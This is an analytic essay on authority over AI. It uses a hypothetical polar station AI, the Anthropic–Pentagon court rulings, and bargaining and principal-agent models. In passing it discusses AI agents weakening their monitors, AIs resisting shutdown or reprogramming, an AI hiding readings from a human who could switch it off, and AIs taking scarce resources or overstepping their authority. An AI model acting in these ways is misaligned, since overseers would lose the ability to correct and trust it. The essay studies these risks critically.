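| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Whom the statute covers** | An "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
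| **Whether bad intent is necessary** | Yes, and Anthropic had shown none | No |
| **Why the government acted** | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| **Result** | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, by two judges to one |

The wording of the statutes explains much of the difference. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the appeals court accepted that the California judge had reasonably found no bad motive, and held that the statute it was applying did not require one. But the wording cannot explain why the courts also disagreed about the government's reasons.

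The appeals court's reasoning matters more than the result for the question of who controls an AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the judges relied on the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could, in theory, send updates. They thought a supplier could manipulate a product just by training it to refuse certain tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, who objected that a contractor in this position must either accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

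In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 18 November, when the administration urged the court to refuse it (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The designation that the appeals court upheld therefore remains in force and still shuts Anthropic out of Pentagon work. The California court's permanent injunction against the other designation, which was made under a different statute, also remains in force, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

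The two sides disagreed about whether a company that shapes a model in training and sets terms for its use gains some real authority over what an army does with it. Nobody suggested that Claude itself might have such authority. Both sides agreed that the right to make military decisions belonged to the Pentagon and not to private companies, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly.

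The appeals court seems right that training gives a supplier lasting influence, but it is less clear that this influence amounts to control. A manufacturer that limits its vans to sixty miles an hour affects every journey in them, but it doesn't decide where anybody drives. National Law Review warns that on the court's reading, the government could treat a software company as a risk merely because it can send out updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Lazar's measures are more useful than a yes-or-no test. Anthropic's two limits were narrow in scope, though they could matter enormously in the few cases they covered, and the company could not add a third to a model the Pentagon was already using.

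Another difficulty for the view is that several parties may control the AI. Anthropic trained Claude, cloud companies hosted and tested it, and the Pentagon decided what to ask it and could stop using it. At the station, the company that built the AI chose its training, the programme wrote its orders, and Ana gives it tasks every morning. A decision to close the laboratory may depend on all three.

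Ana also lacks the Pentagon's best protection, which was having other suppliers to turn to. Hegseth could threaten to leave Anthropic because other companies wanted the contract, and in Emerson's terms these alternatives kept the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic low. No rival supplier can reach Ana before the spring.

### When the owner's control lapses

Lazar thinks a machine can sometimes have power of its own, rather than being an instrument that somebody can direct or at least replace, as in the cases so far. On his test, it very likely does if it can substantially affect someone and could do otherwise, and nobody else effectively controls it. Software that applies rules its designers wrote is probably just their tool, but a system that learned its behaviour may hold the power itself if it acts too fast or on too large a scale for its designers to control. He thinks ChatGPT and Claude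 are already "pretty clear cases" of systems that exercise power over their users.

GPT-4o offers some support for this. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model overly flattering and agreeable, then had to withdraw it. OpenAI could remove the behaviour once it noticed the problem, but does not seem to have chosen that behaviour. For a while, a system that many people talked to every day was influencing their beliefs in a way its owner had not intended.

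Whether the model had power of its own during that time depends on what "effective control" means, which the test does not specify. OpenAI never lost effective control if being able to eventually replace the system is enough, but it probably never had it if control requires steering what the system does from one conversation to the next. The sensible answer depends on how quickly harm can occur. Withdrawing a model within days may be soon enough to deal with flattery. But a pipe at the station can freeze in a few hours, and an owner that can respond only after the pipe has burst does not effectively control the heating.

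An owner can also lose some control over an AI while still monitoring it. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the systems that monitored them.

When one party loses control, however, the AI does not always gain it. After delivering Claude, Anthropic could no longer alter or stop it, but the Pentagon could stop using it and refuse to install the next version. Control had mostly passed to another human institution. Supporting the reply requires a case in which nobody can direct the system or do without it.

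Someone who holds the view can still say that the owner is responsible after losing control of the AI. A shipowner who sends out a vessel with no crew and no way to recall it is to blame for whatever it hits. This seems right, and it is a good reason to keep asking who set the system up. But although the owner's responsibility may entitle the victims to compensation, it doesn't give them anyone who can change the ship's course.

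### If the programme cannot reach the station

Suppose a storm destroys the station's antenna in June, and no aircraft can land to repair it. The AI still controls the heat, so it can substantially affect Ana. It plans for the whole winter and chooses among many schedules, so it could do otherwise. Nobody at home can direct it any longer. It therefore meets all three of Lazar's conditions unless Ana can control it herself. She can switch it off and live in the hut for ten days, but that is a weak kind of control. The AI was arguably the programme's instrument in May, but by the end of June it probably holds power over her in its own right.

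The AI has not gained any authority, because losing a radio signal gives nobody a right to decide. Before the telegraph, naval captains had wide powers at sea because their governments couldn't send them orders, but those powers came from commissions they had received before sailing. Similarly, if the programme's standing orders assign fuel allocation to the AI whenever contact fails, the AI has delegated authority over it, although the programme can't revoke that authority until somebody repairs the antenna. If the orders don't cover loss of contact, Ana and the AI must still agree on major decisions. An AI that closed the laboratory without Ana's agreement would be exceeding its authority, even if nobody could stop it.

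Delegating control of the fuel to the AI in advance would still be hard to justify by Lazar's standards. While the link worked, Ana could appeal to the programme, which could correct a bad decision. Once the link failed, she would have nowhere to appeal an order to close the laboratory, even if its wording and the forecast behind it were the same as in May. The people living in the building would then have the best claim to decide. The programme would do better to order in advance that the AI's powers shrink when contact fails, so that the AI could keep the pipes from freezing but could not close a wing without Ana's agreement. With the antenna down, though, nobody outside the station could make the AI follow that order.

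## The view that authority is shared only while each needs the other

On the fifth view, mutual need is the only lasting basis for sharing authority, because someone the AI doesn't need has a say only as long as the AI chooses to give her one. Even if nobody outside the station could hold the AI to its orders, the crew would have some power over it as long as it needed people to replace worn pumps. It would then have a reason to keep the crew warm and to listen to Ana, even if it cared nothing for her.

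The view builds on Emerson's principle that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it. Emerson thought that two parties with equal power can still influence each other strongly. Two children with no other playmate, for example, learn to take turns. If a third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends only one of them, the befriended child starts to get their own way more often, although the other is as good a playmate as before. Ana could lose power in the same way if the programme gave the AI a robot that could change pumps.

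Emerson lists four changes that would restore the balance. The weaker party can care less about what the stronger one supplies, as Ana would if she gave up on the laboratory, or find it elsewhere, as she would if she stocked the hut with more fuel. The stronger party can come to want more from the weaker one. Emerson expected weaker parties to bring this about by offering status, which may not work on an AI. The stronger party can also lose its other sources, as the AI would if Ana persuaded the mechanics to change no pumps without her approval. Ana might also get used to giving way. Emerson calls this "cost reduction" and does not count it as restoring the balance, because she would mind less but depend on the AI just as much.

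### The hope that trade will last

Some writers expect people and AI to keep needing each other, or expect law to protect people if AI stops needing them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, collects several versions of this hope. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that where AI complements people instead of replacing them, they remain indispensable and so keep their bargaining power, both at work and in politics. The economist Robin Hanson trusts law more than shared values. He argues that if people and AIs accept the same laws, people can live on the income from what they own, much as pensioners do.

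Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, offer the most detailed proposal. They would let advanced AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them. Their aim is to protect people from AIs whose goals differ from ours. At present a company may switch off or reprogram such an AI, which gives the AI a reason to resist, and this in turn gives people a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the danger with made-up payoffs:

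| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans hold back** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither attacked. A treaty would not help, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. But a court can enforce a small trade, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking, and they can go on trading.

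This means neither side is compelled to attack, but the danger remains because, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, a side that expects an attack still does best to attack. They hope that granting the rights would signal peaceful intentions. Their argument also requires that neither side knows which trade will be the last. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence, including a finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded see less conflict between them. However, this evidence is about groups of people who still needed each other.

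People might have something to sell even to an AI that was better than them at everything. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300. Economists call this comparative advantage. An AI that was short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers and save its computing power for work it valued more. But if it were short of energy, which people also need to live, it would do better to take the power supply and let them starve. Salib and Goldstein concede this, and also that a powerful enough AI might need nothing from anyone.

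### Two ways to be without the AI

Mohseni's model tests whether being needed is enough to protect people. Humans and AI divide one unit of resources, with humans getting a share $x$ and the AI getting $1-x$. The human payoff is

$$u_H(x) = 1 - e^{-sx}$$

where $s$ is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and $s$ was 1, so their payoff was $1 - e^{-1}$, or about 0.63. If AI makes resources four times as productive for them, they reach the same payoff with a quarter of the total. Mohseni calls the share that leaves humans as well off as before $x_h$, so here $x_h = 1/4$.

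The AI produces whatever it is trying to produce, in an amount that depends on its capability $\kappa$ and on whether humans get enough to keep up the work and infrastructure it relies on:

$$G(x) = \begin{cases} \kappa(1-x) & \text{if } x \ge \bar{x} \\ \theta\,\kappa(1-x) & \text{if } x < \bar{x} \end{cases}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the human share that keeps the AI fully productive, and $\theta$ is its independence from humans. At $\theta = 0$ it can do nothing without them, and at $\theta = 1$ it loses nothing by doing without them. The AI's payoff also gives some weight $\alpha$ to human welfare, which is Mohseni's measure of alignment:

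$$u_A(x) = (1-\alpha)\,G(x) + \alpha\,u_H(x)$$

The model distinguishes between life without the other party and life after bargaining with it fails. Suppose a town fills in its wells when a water company arrives, and the company later triples its price. The townspeople will pay because they have no other water. They are better off with the deal than without one, but worse off than when they had wells. Mohseni calls life with the wells the no-interaction baseline, and life with neither wells nor a deal the disagreement point. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point. For humans this is $(1-\delta)$ times the baseline, where $\delta$ is the fraction of the baseline payoff that they lose if talks fail.

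Suppose the AI doesn't care about humans ($\alpha = 0$) and stays fully productive if they get at least a tenth of the resources ($\bar{x} = 0.1$). It has to give them a quarter of the resources to leave them as well off as before.

| Independence $\theta$ | AI's output without humans | AI's output if humans get a quarter | Can both sides gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.50\kappa$ | $0.75\kappa$ | Yes |
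| 0.75 | $0.75\kappa$ | $0.75\kappa$ | No |
| 0.9 | $0.90\kappa$ | $0.75\kappa$ | No |
| 1 | $1.00\kappa$ | $0.75\kappa$ | No |

A bargain that benefits both sides therefore exists only if $\theta$ is below 0.75. In general, the condition is

$$\theta < 1 - \max(\bar{x}, x_h)$$

Capability does not appear in it, because $\kappa$ multiplies the AI's output both with and without humans. However capable an AI is, its reason to trade with people depends on whether it could manage without them, for example by keeping its own power stations running.

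The condition also shows that comparative advantage can guarantee people a job without guaranteeing that the job supports them as well as their old life did. If people can save the AI any effort, $\theta$ is below 1 and some trade is worthwhile. But if they add only a tenth to the AI's output, it will not pay them a quarter.

At $\theta = 1$, humans have nothing to offer an uncaring AI and can only threaten it. The threat works only if they could cut its potential output by more than a quarter when talks fail. That gets harder as the AI improves, because sabotage that would cut its potential output by half today would cut it by only a twentieth once that output had grown tenfold. Even a successful threat would not make the relationship good for both sides, since the AI would rather have no humans to deal with.

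Being needed may not protect people either. Suppose the AI depends on humans completely ($\theta = 0$) but has all the bargaining power, perhaps because it is more patient and can commit first. Suppose also that humans would lose half their old payoff if talks failed. The AI will give them only the tenth of the resources that keeps them working, so their payoff is $1 - e^{-0.4}$, about 0.33, which is roughly half of what they had before AI. This seems to me the most damaging result for Brynjolfsson's version of the hope, because people can be indispensable and still bargain badly. Competition between AIs for human partners would raise the human share, but never above $1-\theta$.

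### How much the AI would have to care

Once the AI needs nobody and fears nobody, people do as well as before only if it cares about them. If it also has all the bargaining power, the alignment required is

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\kappa}{\kappa + u_H'(x_h)}$$

where $u_H'(x_h)$ is what humans gain from a little more than the share that restores their old payoff. When $s = 4$, this is about 1.47. The required alignment is then 0.87 for an AI with capability 10, 0.985 at capability 100 and 0.9985 at 1,000. The particular numbers depend on the units in which one measures the two payoffs, but in any units the requirement approaches perfect alignment as capability grows. The more the AI could do with the humans' share, the more it must care about them to leave it alone.

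This result depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which says that as the AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from extra resources grows without limit compared with what those resources are worth to humans. For example, an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible can always use another computer, unlike one that wants to keep a building at eighteen degrees. When Mohseni ran the model with goals whose value did not grow with capability, none of the thousands of combinations of assumptions tested required an alignment of 0.9 or more.

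The premise also fails if resources become more productive for humans as fast as they do for the AI, because people would then need less and less of them. Mohseni answers that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce the amounts only so far. That is true, but it doesn't show that an AI's demand for resources has no limit, and developers might be able to choose goals that limit it.

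The failure of trade at $\theta = 1$ doesn't depend on the premise, but it does require the AI's independence to reach that level. Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that independence rises with capability. If new jobs that only people can do keep appearing, $\theta$ may never reach 1. The writer Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni cites, raises a different objection, that an AI with no need of humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that if the AI can get everything it wants without taking anything of theirs, they keep what they had. But it could outbid them for land and energy without any hostility, and they would then be worse off than without it.

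Salib and Goldstein agree with Mohseni that trade protects people only while they have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein expect this to last well after AIs surpass people at every task, and they would use that time to write rules, such as a ban on AIs improving themselves without human oversight. Mohseni argues that once people have no leverage, somebody must still enforce the rules, and if the enforcer is another AI, their protection depends on whether that AI cares about them. On either account, people should agree terms while they can still refuse them, because an AI that will soon be much stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's bargain unless something binds it in advance.

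### From populations to one station

Mohseni's model treats humanity as one party and every AI system in use as the other, so the threshold of 0.75 doesn't apply to one commander and one machine. The calculation of required alignment doesn't apply either, because an AI ordered to keep a station running until spring may have quite modest goals.

The distinction between never having had the AI and losing it now does carry over. Suppose that until last year the crew heated the whole station by hand, and that the programme removed most of the manual controls when it installed the AI. If the AI had never been installed, Ana would have a warm station and more work. If she and the AI fall out in July, she gets ten days in the hut. She will accept any terms better than the hut, including many worse than what she had last year. The AI has this advantage even if it never threatened her, because the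 programme created it by removing the controls.

Ana's leverage also depends on whether the AI can get what it needs from somebody else. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can supply the same thing, each gets only what it would have if talks failed, however badly the AI needs it. Suppose four mechanics can replace the worn pump. If one refuses until the AI reopens the laboratory, the AI can turn to another who only wants a warmer cabin. But if all four agree to replace no pumps without Ana's approval, the AI has nobody else to ask, and Ana's leverage lasts only as long as they keep to that agreement. Emerson saw the same process in the formation of trade unions.

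If the station can run for six weeks on a worn pump but the hut stays warm for only ten days, the AI can outlast a strike unless the crew have first stored far more fuel in the hut.

The legal proposals are less useful at the station. No court can enforce a contract there in July, and both sides know roughly when the winter will end. As the first aircraft's arrival gets closer, each side has fewer future trades to lose by breaking a promise. Both also need the same scarce fuel, the crew to stay alive and the AI to run its computers. This is close to the case in which Salib and Goldstein concede that trade breaks down. The programme could help by holding the AI to account in the spring for its conduct over the winter, if the AI cared about the programme's verdict and could not alter the records.

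### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the idea of mutual need to whole societies, arguing that states and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because states and economies cannot run without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, so they have reason to educate them and keep them productive. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

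If AI does most of the work, both the tax revenue and the soldiers' refusals could disappear. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income, so they depend less on their citizens, and their citizens have less influence over them. This could happen without any AI seizing power. Firms and governments would each replace people because machines were cheaper or better, and those that didn't would lose out to competitors. Elections could continue, and crime might even fall, while voters gradually lost influence over what the state did.

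Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and sharing out the money would shift the problem from the economy to the state. People who once supported the government through their taxes would now depend on it for their income, which would give it leverage over them just as it stopped needing them. They would be much better off with the money than without it, but in Emerson's terms the payments would make them more dependent on the state without making it more dependent on them.

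The oil comparison supports only a tendency, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently survive a large income that does not come from taxing wages. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army, while Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that would not need its citizens for that work.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their account treats people as passive while technology drives everything. The account includes feedback that worsens the decline in human influence but none that slows it. People have organised against machines that threatened their living, as English textile workers did in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters drew attention to the issue by striking in 2023. Jedlička adds that the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI very differently,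 so a loss of influence that is both global and permanent is unlikely.

Jedlička is right that a forecast that ignores resistance is incomplete, and differences between countries are a good reason to doubt that the same thing will happen everywhere. But a strike works because an employer needs the strikers, so the screenwriters' example supports the view that influence depends on being needed. Jedlička also acknowledges that the textile workers' revolt had little lasting direct effect. Resistance is most likely to succeed early, before the people resisting are easy to replace. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly links gradual disempowerment to growing dependence and to the loss of practical ways to contest or replace AI systems.

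Some people would lose influence faster than others. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls something the AI depends on, such as its supply of chips. This group stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence passes 0.92, even if the AI cares about nobody. For everyone else to stay better off, the AI's alignment must be 0.81 even when its independence is only 0.5. The gap comes from assuming that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose if talks fail, which seems realistic for people who don't own the chips. Other people's power would endanger them well before any AI could do without humanity.

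### Whether leverage gives anyone a right

This explains who gets what, but leverage doesn't seem to give anyone a right to decide. A mechanic who hid the only spare pump could make everyone at the station, including the AI, take his wishes seriously, but he would not gain the right to choose the experiments. Ana would still have her say under the standing orders even if the AI found a way to replace pumps using a robot arm and she lost her leverage.

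Emerson offered part of an answer by treating authority as power that a group supports and limits. In his example, a dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the other lecturers would back the demand. If the dean ordered the lecturer to polish the dean's car, they would side with the lecturer. Ana's authority over the laboratory might likewise consist in the crew's readiness to back her if the AI ignored the standing orders. This explains how a weaker party's formal right can have some force, but not what makes the right a good one, since a frightened crew might back a bully just as firmly.

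The view is better defended as a claim about which rights last. A right that nobody can enforce lasts only while the stronger party respects it, so a programme that wants Ana to keep her say should make sure the AI still needs something from her. This is sound advice for the station's designers, but it assumes that she ought to have a say.

One of Mohseni's further results bears more directly on authority. It assumes that people value being able to correct the AI as well as having enough to live on, and that nothing they could consume would make up for losing all control. When the AI has all the bargaining power, they are better off than before only if it cares enough about them to accept correction. The more likely they are to use their control to correct it, the more it must care. An AI might therefore give up little by keeping everyone warm and fed, yet still have reason to refuse them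 a say. But the model treats a say as something people want, like heat, so it can show what the AI would give up by granting Ana a say, not whether she is entitled to one.

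## Who decides when the AI knows more

Suppose the programme rewrites the standing orders so that Ana has the final say about the laboratory and no longer needs the AI's agreement. The AI still measures the fuel, forecasts how long it will last and draws up the plans she chooses from. If she signs whatever it recommends, it is hard to say that she decides, but it is unclear whether she has lost anything, because she could refuse tomorrow.

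Economists studied this problem in companies long before it arose with AI. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how someone can have formal authority, the right to decide, without real authority over what happens. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's directors, but the directors may follow the top executives, who often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. Aghion and Tirole modeled how much control a boss can lose to a better-informed subordinate while keeping all her formal rights.

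### How a final say can become empty

The model has a principal, here Ana, who holds the formal right to decide, and an agent, here the AI, who investigates the options and recommends one. Suppose fuel is running short and there are several ways to save it. They look alike to anyone who hasn't studied them, but at least one would be a disaster, such as letting a wing cool until its pipes burst. Ana has probability $E$ of learning what every option would do, and the AI has probability $e$. Whoever doesn't learn this learns nothing about any of the options.

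If Ana knows the options, she picks her favourite, whatever the AI recommends. If only the AI knows them, it recommends its own favourite. She approves it, because guessing could be disastrous and the AI's plan is at least no worse for her than doing nothing. If neither of them knows, nothing happens. The AI's choice therefore prevails with probability

$$(1-E)\,e$$

| | Ana well informed ($E = 0.9$, $e = 0.9$) | Ana poorly informed ($E = 0.05$, $e = 0.95$) |
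|---|---|---|
| **Ana's choice prevails** | 90% | 5% |
| **The AI's choice prevails** | 9% | about 90% |
| **Nothing happens** | 1% | about 5% |

Ana has the same formal authority in both columns, but it affects far more decisions in the first. Suppose the programme gave the final say to the AI instead. If only one of them knew the options, the informed one's favourite would still be chosen, so the change would matter only when both knew the options and disagreed. Both know the options 81% of the time in the first column and just under 5% in the second, where Ana is poorly informed. If they favour the same plan four times out of five, giving the AI the final say would change about 16% of decisions in the first column and fewer than 1% in the second.

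The model overstates Ana's power by assuming that the principal can always reverse the agent's decision. The station's AI runs the valves, so she may not get what she wants even when she knows exactly what that is.

In another respect it is too harsh. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that an uninformed principal is powerless only if she would accept any plan the agent might propose. If one of the AI's possible plans would be worse for Ana than doing nothing, she can refuse to sign until the AI proves that it isn't proposing that plan. This works only if she can check the evidence, for example by reading a gauge herself. Being able to refuse still gives her a real share of authority, even if she doesn't understand boilers.

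Aghion and Tirole mention two ordinary reasons why a principal becomes poorly informed. One is overload, when she oversees too many activities, and the other is urgency, when she has no time to investigate. External members of a thesis jury who get involved only once the document is finished usually have to accept it. Ana is in the same position whenever a pipe starts to freeze. The programme could let the AI act first and let her reverse the decision afterwards, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. Because reversing a decision has drawbacks of its own, she would do so only when the mistake was large.

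Her knowledge may also shrink the longer she relies on the AI. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, argue that public offices that delegate work to AI can lose the expertise they would need to take the work back. In their UK survey experiment, descriptions of efficient government AI raised people's trust in government but lowered their sense of control. The experiment measured only how people feel about delegation. In the model, Ana could feel fully in charge at $E = 0.05$, since nobody ever overrules her.

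### Shared interests and the advantage of ignorance

Whether Ana should mind that the AI decides 90% of the time depends on how often they want the same thing. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the AI's favourite plan is also hers, and suppose for simplicity that any other plan the AI would recommend is worth nothing to her. She then gets what she wants with probability

$$E + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha$$

With $E = 0.05$ and $e = 0.95$, that is 95% if they always agree, 50% if they agree half the time and 23% if they agree one time in five. The AI has the same real authority in all three cases. Good alignment makes the AI's control harmless to Ana without returning any of it to her.

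Aghion and Tirole show that a principal can gain by knowing less. An agent who expects her to overrule him has less reason to investigate, since his work will often be wasted. Suppose the AI investigates with probability $e = 1 - E$, where $E$ is the probability that Ana is informed, and that they favour the same plan nine times out of ten. If she learns nothing, the AI always investigates and she gets what she wants 90% of the time. If she is informed half the time, she gets it only 72.5% of the time. Even leaving aside the effort of learning, she would have to be informed about 89% of the time to do as well as she does knowing nothing.

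This result seems less relevant to the station than to a company, because the AI reads the sensors whether or not Ana will listen to it, and it doesn't get discouraged. A similar problem could arise if its training had rewarded it only for plans that people adopted, but that would be a better reason to change the training than to keep the commander ignorant.

More worryingly, the model implies that an agent who can be overruled may have reason to keep the principal uninformed. If she learns more, she may choose a plan that he also likes, but he loses decisions he would otherwise have controlled. In the simplest version, he benefits from telling her more only if the chance that they favour the same plan ($\alpha$) is greater than the chance that he is informed ($e$). An AI that is informed 95% of the time would therefore have reason to help Ana understand the boilers only if they favoured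 the same plan more than 95% of the time. The better informed the AI is, the closer their interests must be before it gains by informing her. An agent who holds the formal right to decide has no such reason for silence, since a better-informed principal can't overrule him and may be useful when he is stuck.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the model to AI. It compares an AI's goals to an employment contract, which can never cover everything the employer cares about. The goals that designers write down will therefore differ from what people want, and an AI capable of strategy may act on the difference. Researchers who modelled human control had usually assumed that the AI would use people's past behaviour to predict whether they would intervene. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the AI's beliefs about what people know should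 matter too. For example, an AI that expects Ana to switch it off only if she sees a certain reading has a reason not to show her that reading.

They call this part of their paper speculative because nobody knew how such systems would develop, but it identifies a weakness in any scheme that gives the person a veto and relies on the AI to report the facts. The veto can give the AI an incentive to report less, which is another reason for Ana to have her own gauges.

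### Whoever writes the list

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an informed principal learns about every option, but Ana may learn only about those on the AI's list. If all three of the AI's plans close the laboratory, she can study them for a week and choose freely among them, but the laboratory will close whichever one she picks.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system that proposes the options and describes their trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers still have to sign off. The paper's main claim is that a manager can change the instructions she gives the system, but she cannot change how the company trained it, and that training determines which recommendations it will make at all.

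Park tested this on 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the model must advise the factory either to carry on and monitor it or to halt production. Park asked each model the question 50 times, then asked again with an added reason to favour the less cautious option, such as looming bankruptcy. Before safety and instruction training, Meta's Llama reversed its usual recommendation in 67% of the cases where it had first favoured caution. After that training, it did so in 8.8%. A small OpenAI model reversed itself in 25% of such cases and a small Anthropic model in 1.7%, and neither did so in dilemmas about physical safety or honesty.

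Park also had both versions of Llama rank the groups affected by a decision. After the training, the model put shareholders first 28% of the time, down from 69%, and customers first 42% of the time, up from 8%. A company that used the trained model would get the new priorities too, probably without knowing they had changed.

These results support the view that authority lies with whoever controls the AI, since a few training decisions shaped what every later user could get the model to recommend. They don't show that the models should have been easier to steer. Ana should be glad of an AI that won't recommend running the boilers past their safe pressure, even when she wants the laboratory open. No managers took part in the experiment, and a real one could have thought of a third option or ignored the advice. How much the list matters depends on how often people do that.

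### Whether people overrule AI in the right cases

The principal in the model always knows whether she is informed, but a real person has to guess when she knows better than the AI. Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reports that the ideal has been defined as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

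In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying or assessing used cars whether the asking prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable. Each participant saw photographs, specifications and advice from an AI, and the experimenters chose the advertisements so that the AI was right 75% of the time.

Participants overruled the AI in 30.5% of their decisions, and about two thirds of those overrulings were mistakes. Their final answers were right 64% of the time, so they would have done better by always obeying. They had some ability to spot the AI's errors, but not enough to justify overruling it so often. They rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. If they had rejected the same amount at random, they would have been right only 60% of the time.

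When the AI explained its advice, participants accepted more of its correct advice but caught no more of its errors. Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. These participants accepted correct advice in 75% of cases instead of 70%, but rejected wrong advice in 36% of cases instead of 42%. They treated agreement between the two assessments as a sign that the AI was right, although the experimenters had made sure that it wasn't. An AI that reveals more about how it reached its advice can therefore end up with more real authority than one that reveals less.

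The pattern is similar on questions where an AI is unsure, which is where a human check should be most useful. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 such questions and could see the AI's suggestions. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong.

Other experiments are more encouraging. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams of people and AIs in a question-answering game. The AIs misled the humans in only 1.7% of the cases where the humans had started with the right answer, while the humans missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from AI help. But when several AIs agreed on a wrong answer, they misled the humans more than 10% of the time. Expertise also seems to help. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), both tutors and members of the public followed wrong AI suggestions about tutoring, but the tutors followed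 fewer of them with most kinds of AI assistance.

The used-car experiment supports followers of Raz, who would have Ana defer to the AI on subjects where it judges better. It also weakens the case for relying on her final say to catch the AI's mistakes. If she did no better than the car buyers, she would approve about six in ten of its bad plans and block more than a quarter of its good ones. She may well do better, since she knows the station and the buyers were judging strangers' cars, but the only way to find out is to count how many bad plans she approves and how many good ones she blocks.

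### Changing her mind

The AI may talk Ana out of her own view. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who persuade others for sport or for a living. Its four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked for a median of 14 minutes with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the proposals and done about eight hours of paid research. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

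The AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. Participants in the last experiment could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised funds for the charity, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

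In a field experiment with much longer exposure, covert AI persuasion had almost no effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

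The two studies agree about open conversation but differ about daily life, because people rarely go to a chatbot to have their minds changed. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly finds no evidence that AI is as persuasive outside the laboratory as it is inside.

Ana's situation is closer to the open conversation. She can't plan the winter's fuel without consulting the AI that measures it, whereas a voter can avoid discussing economic policy with a chatbot. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline is reassuring about elections, but it would come too late for Ana, who would have signed the order to close the laboratory the same afternoon she talked to the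 AI.

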